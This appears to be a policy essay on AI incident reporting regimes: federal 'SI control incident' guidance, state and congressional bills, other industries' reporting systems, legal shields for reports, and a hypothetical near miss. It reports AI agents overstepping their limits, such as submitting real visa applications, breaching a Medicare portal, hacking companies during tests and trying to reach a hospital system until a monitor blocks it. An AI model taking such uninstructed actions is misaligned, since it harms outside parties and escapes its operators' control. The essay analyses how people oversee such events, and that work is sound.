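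NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, defines new terms. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

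*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice visa form but could not load it. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The episode looks much like a control incident, although nobody had hacked the model or its target.

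The guidance is broader than SB 53 in some ways and narrower in others:

| Event | California's SB 53 | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company during a test, and nobody is hurt | Usually not reportable | Control incident |
| A monitor stops an agent just before it escapes | Usually not reportable | Near miss |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and someone dies as a result | Reportable | Not a control incident, because people directed the theft |
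| A model gives a user expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Reportable | Not a control incident, because the user directed the model |

California could therefore hardly treat the guidance as equivalent to its whole reporting section. It might accept the guidance for loss of control alone, but developers would have to follow two sets of definitions.

Even the agencies describe the new term differently. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) says control incidents have "real-world impacts", while the guidance includes purely internal events. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside the company's network would meet the guidance's definition but perhaps not the NSA's description. A common severity scale might settle such cases, but the guidance lists it as future work. Until it exists, each company must devise its own scoring.

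The guidance would produce much better material for learning than California's four-item form. According to Hoefer, it calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis, and it creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Its ten practices end with coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

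But all ten practices are voluntary. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does tell companies to coordinate with victims, but victims cannot enforce a voluntary practice. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users also still need to be clearer, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people.

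### The White House asks for immediate disclosure

In early October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to immediately disclose any incident involving one of their models and promptly repair any damage. Hoefer reports that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

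The demand goes further than the guidance, which contains only recommendations, but it does not by itself create a legal duty. It is also unclear when disclosure would become due. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. A rule of immediate disclosure could have shortened only the delay between Anthropic noticing and the police finding out.

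Fischer and Presta describe two other cases that suggest what a federal process could improve. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but took a month to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

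A named contact and a short first report, with details to follow, would have addressed OpenAI's delay. Michael's process could provide both within the United States. But companies already have channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, so it could also add to the duplication if a report to one official doesn't reach the others.

### Two bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the duty covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would have to report the most serious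 incidents to congressional leaders and relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

The bill might not reduce the number of reports. From January 2027, a developer that suffers a critical safety incident may owe separate reports to California, New York and Illinois, and the federal report would be a fourth. California could accept the federal report in place of its own, because the federal deadline of seven days is stricter than California's 15, although California also requires notice within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so they would have less reason to treat a seven-day rule as equivalent. If only California accepted the federal report, the developer would still owe three reports.

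H.R. 9333 reached the House in mid-June. According to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the bill would define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and catastrophes, and would create a path to federal incident reporting that begins with voluntary reports. McGregor expects the terms and thresholds to be politically difficult. A shared vocabulary could make reports easier to combine, but voluntary reporting would let companies report only their least embarrassing failures.

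Neither bill had created a duty to report by 30 November 2026.

### Lessons from nine industries

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim take a wider view in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care, and identified seven choices that any system must make:

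| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside groups, governments |
| Kind of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far events have gone | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
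| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

The choices constrain one another. Engineers will probably report few mistakes to a system that also fines their employer for them. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, and suggested that governments may need a separate system for each. That is a better reason for overlapping channels than the hope that more agencies will find more failures.

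Some of their evidence shows that an extra channel can add both reports and details. By one estimate, the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also filed. However, these reporters had less to fear than an AI company would, because people don't get sued for failing to spot wildlife.

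A single contact point can also work across agencies with different aims. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the right agency. Callers do not need to know which agency is responsible, although each agency may later ask them for different information. European governments could not agree on a similar entry point for cyber incidents.

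Sending reports to a neutral recipient, as aviation does, would not guarantee success. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more eager to take part. Aviation's voluntary programmes had the support of strong unions, while AI developers compete fiercely and hardly any of their staff belong to a union.

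Limiting any reporting system to frontier developers would also exclude many of the people who see AI fail. Matias and Zhang point out that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. They want incident reporting that is independent and covers models below the frontier. A channel for users and ordinary businesses would be one way to do this, and it resembles Dixon and Frase's hybrid approach.

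### GovAI, Carnegie and the OECD

GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, concentrates on candour and learning. It recommends that lawmakers:

- require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
- make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, and specify which data developers must keep;
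- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

These recommendations cover all five steps from failure to fix, which few existing laws do. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose model had attacked it. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, would leave most near misses to voluntary exchange. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how Forum members use their sharing agreement were unclear, so outsiders cannot judge whether voluntary exchange works.

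The main practical problem with mandatory near-miss reports is volume. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, 20 harmful AI incidents a year would mean 6,000 near misses. Hospital incident reporting in England quickly produced more reports than anyone had time to read.

A regulator would therefore need a way to choose which reports to examine first. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie study, list this sorting among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Their advice may carry some weight because one of the study's writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports. They also expect governments elsewhere to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If so, a developer with customers worldwide will have several authorities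 to report to, whatever the states and Washington agree.

The 2025 reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers those recipients a common format. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a benchmark meant to work across countries and industries. Like the FIRE format for banks, it would make reports easier to compare but would not change who must report or when. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, so it would need extending to cover near misses.

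Sidhu and colleagues usefully distinguish between laws that define an incident differently and databases that categorize the same incident differently. Differing legal definitions give companies different obligations, which someone must eventually reconcile. Databases can use different categories without needing to be reconciled, because one may describe the cause of an incident and another the harm. Governments could therefore agree on a basic record of what happened and let each agency add its own labels.

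### Why companies avoid writing failures down

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies and governments would eventually contribute their own records. Eight years later, most have not. McGregor blames liability. A record of harm caused by an AI product is close to what a plaintiff needs to win a lawsuit, so the companies that best understand their failures have the strongest reason not to document them.

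Recent cases have strengthened that incentive. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

McGregor therefore advises governments to start with security incidents. Officials and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and both generally see this as in their interest. Collecting evidence of harm to customers would meet more resistance. Security incidents are probably the easiest place to begin, but a system limited to them would leave out discrimination in hiring and dangerous medical advice until governments widened it. It might also leave out a false police tip.

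McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn each incident into new engineering requirements, worded so as not to increase liability. This advice is harder to accept. Engineers given an instruction such as "block outside connections from test machines" would learn what to build but not what went wrong. The instruction would also stay inside the company. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers' control of cyber investigations often leaves companies with less to learn from, and the same could happen with AI incidents.

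### Should courts see the reports?

Lawmakers could instead protect incident reports from use in court. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, but this result is consistent with the evidence from hospitals and cybersecurity.

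In the earlier illustration, reporting cost the company $2m, while hiding the incident carried an expected loss of $1m, so it stayed silent. If $1.2m of the reporting cost came from the risk that plaintiffs would use the report, full protection against that use would cut the cost to $0.8m, and the company would report.

Companies that disclose incidents risk investigations as well as lawsuits. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, though it arguably had no duty to. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office may well have been right to want more, but another company could conclude that it is safer not to notify anyone unless the law clearly requires it.

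Victims have a strong case against legal protection for incident reports. The developer holds the logs, and the victim may not know that an AI agent was involved. Criminal law may offer little help, because the main US computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. A victim who sues for compensation may need to show what the developer knew beforehand, and a candid incident report could be the best evidence.

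Secrecy can also endanger people who have not yet been hurt. Wei and Heim cite manufacturers that used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent failures, and a broad shield would weaken that incentive.

How much victims lose depends on whether the company would have written the report anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 AI incidents each injure one person in a year, and that companies report 40 of them if victims can use the reports in court and 80 if they can't. Protecting the reports from use in court would then inform the authorities of 40 more incidents, but 40 victims would lose a report they could have used. The other 60 would lose nothing, because no reports on their incidents would have existed without the protection. Some of them might gain, if an agency that received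 a report told them what had happened.

There are several ways to give companies some protection without leaving victims empty-handed.

| Approach | What courts cannot use | What victims can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the report but not the facts | The report itself | Logs, messages and witnesses |
| Split the report in two | The company's analysis of causes | Its account of what happened |
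| Safe harbour with conditions | Whatever the law lists, if the company meets the conditions | Everything, if it does not |
| Protect near misses only | Reports of events that hurt nobody | Reports of harm |

For cyberattacks, CIRCIA protects only the report. Suppose a company reports that its staff saw an agent using the internet without permission on 1 March and let the test continue until the 5th. Under the same approach, a plaintiff could not show the report to a jury, but could question the staff under oath and demand their messages from those days. Gathering this evidence would take longer and cost more than reading one document, and would work only if the plaintiff knew something had happened and the company had kept its records. A duty to tell victims and GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would therefore matter as much as protecting the report.

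Splitting the report would give victims who cannot afford that search a plain account of the event, while engineers could discuss causes more freely in the protected part. Separating facts from analysis is difficult, however. "The monitor was off" is a fact, but adding "because managers wanted faster tests" makes it analysis, and that explanation is what a plaintiff would most want to have.

Lawmakers could limit safe-harbour protection to companies that report on time, warn the victims, keep the logs and leave out nothing important. Kentucky's courts and Denmark's aviation law already make protection depend on filing a required report. Cruise would not have qualified in 2023, because its report omitted the most important fact. GovAI sensibly suggests running pilots first, since nobody knows how much protection AI companies would need to write more candid reports.

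Protecting near-miss reports seems to harm victims least, because nobody has been hurt yet. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. But a near-miss report can become valuable evidence later. If a company reports a near miss in May and the same fault injures someone in July, the May report proves that the company had a warning. If the report could lose its protection after the injury, engineers would have a reason to hold back in May. A reasonable compromise is to keep the report protected but let the victim obtain the May logs, though this again depends on someone having kept them.

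### One near miss under three systems

Suppose Company A hires a contractor to run hacking tests on a new frontier model. The contractor mistakenly leaves a path open from the test network to the internet. An agent finds the path and tries to log in to a hospital's booking system, but a monitor blocks the attempt before anything leaves the network. The contractor has set up tests for Company B in the same way.

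Under today's separate duties, probably nobody outside Company A and the contractor would hear of it. No one suffered harm and the agent did not deceive its developer, so California, New York and Illinois would not require a report. A company that had signed the EU's code of practice might only need to consider the event when reviewing its safety documents. Company A could tell NIST, the NSA and CISA voluntarily. Otherwise, Company A would fix its own tests while Company B's remained exposed.

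A single portal would not help under the current legal definitions, because Company A would still have nothing to file. If lawmakers also made near misses reportable, Company A would send one report to every authority, including the Illinois attorney general. Its lawyers might describe the event as "an attempted connection that existing controls prevented", which is accurate but leaves out the contractor. The authorities would know about the near miss, but they could not warn Company B about the faulty setup unless someone asked a follow-up question.

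An engineer at Company A could report the event to a confidential neutral body without naming the company to a regulator. An analyst would call to ask why the path was open, learn about the contractor, and alert the contractor and its other clients. Company B could close the path the same day. The contractor has so few clients that it might guess which one made the report, but that would matter less if the law banned retaliation. This system would also produce nothing if the engineer chose not to report.

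| Who learns | Separate duties, current definitions | One portal, near misses included | Confidential neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Probably nothing | That Company A had a near miss | Perhaps a general warning, without names |
| The contractor | Only what Company A tells it | Only what Company A tells it | What it set up wrongly |
| Company B | Nothing | Little, unless an authority investigates | That its own tests may be exposed |
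| The hospital | Nothing | Perhaps a warning from an authority | Perhaps a warning, without Company A's name |

Suppose Company B ignores the alert, and a month later one of its agents uses the open path to break into the hospital. The law could let the hospital use the alert in court to show that Company B had received a warning. It could still protect the engineer's original report, because the alert wouldn't reveal who at Company A had reported the problem.
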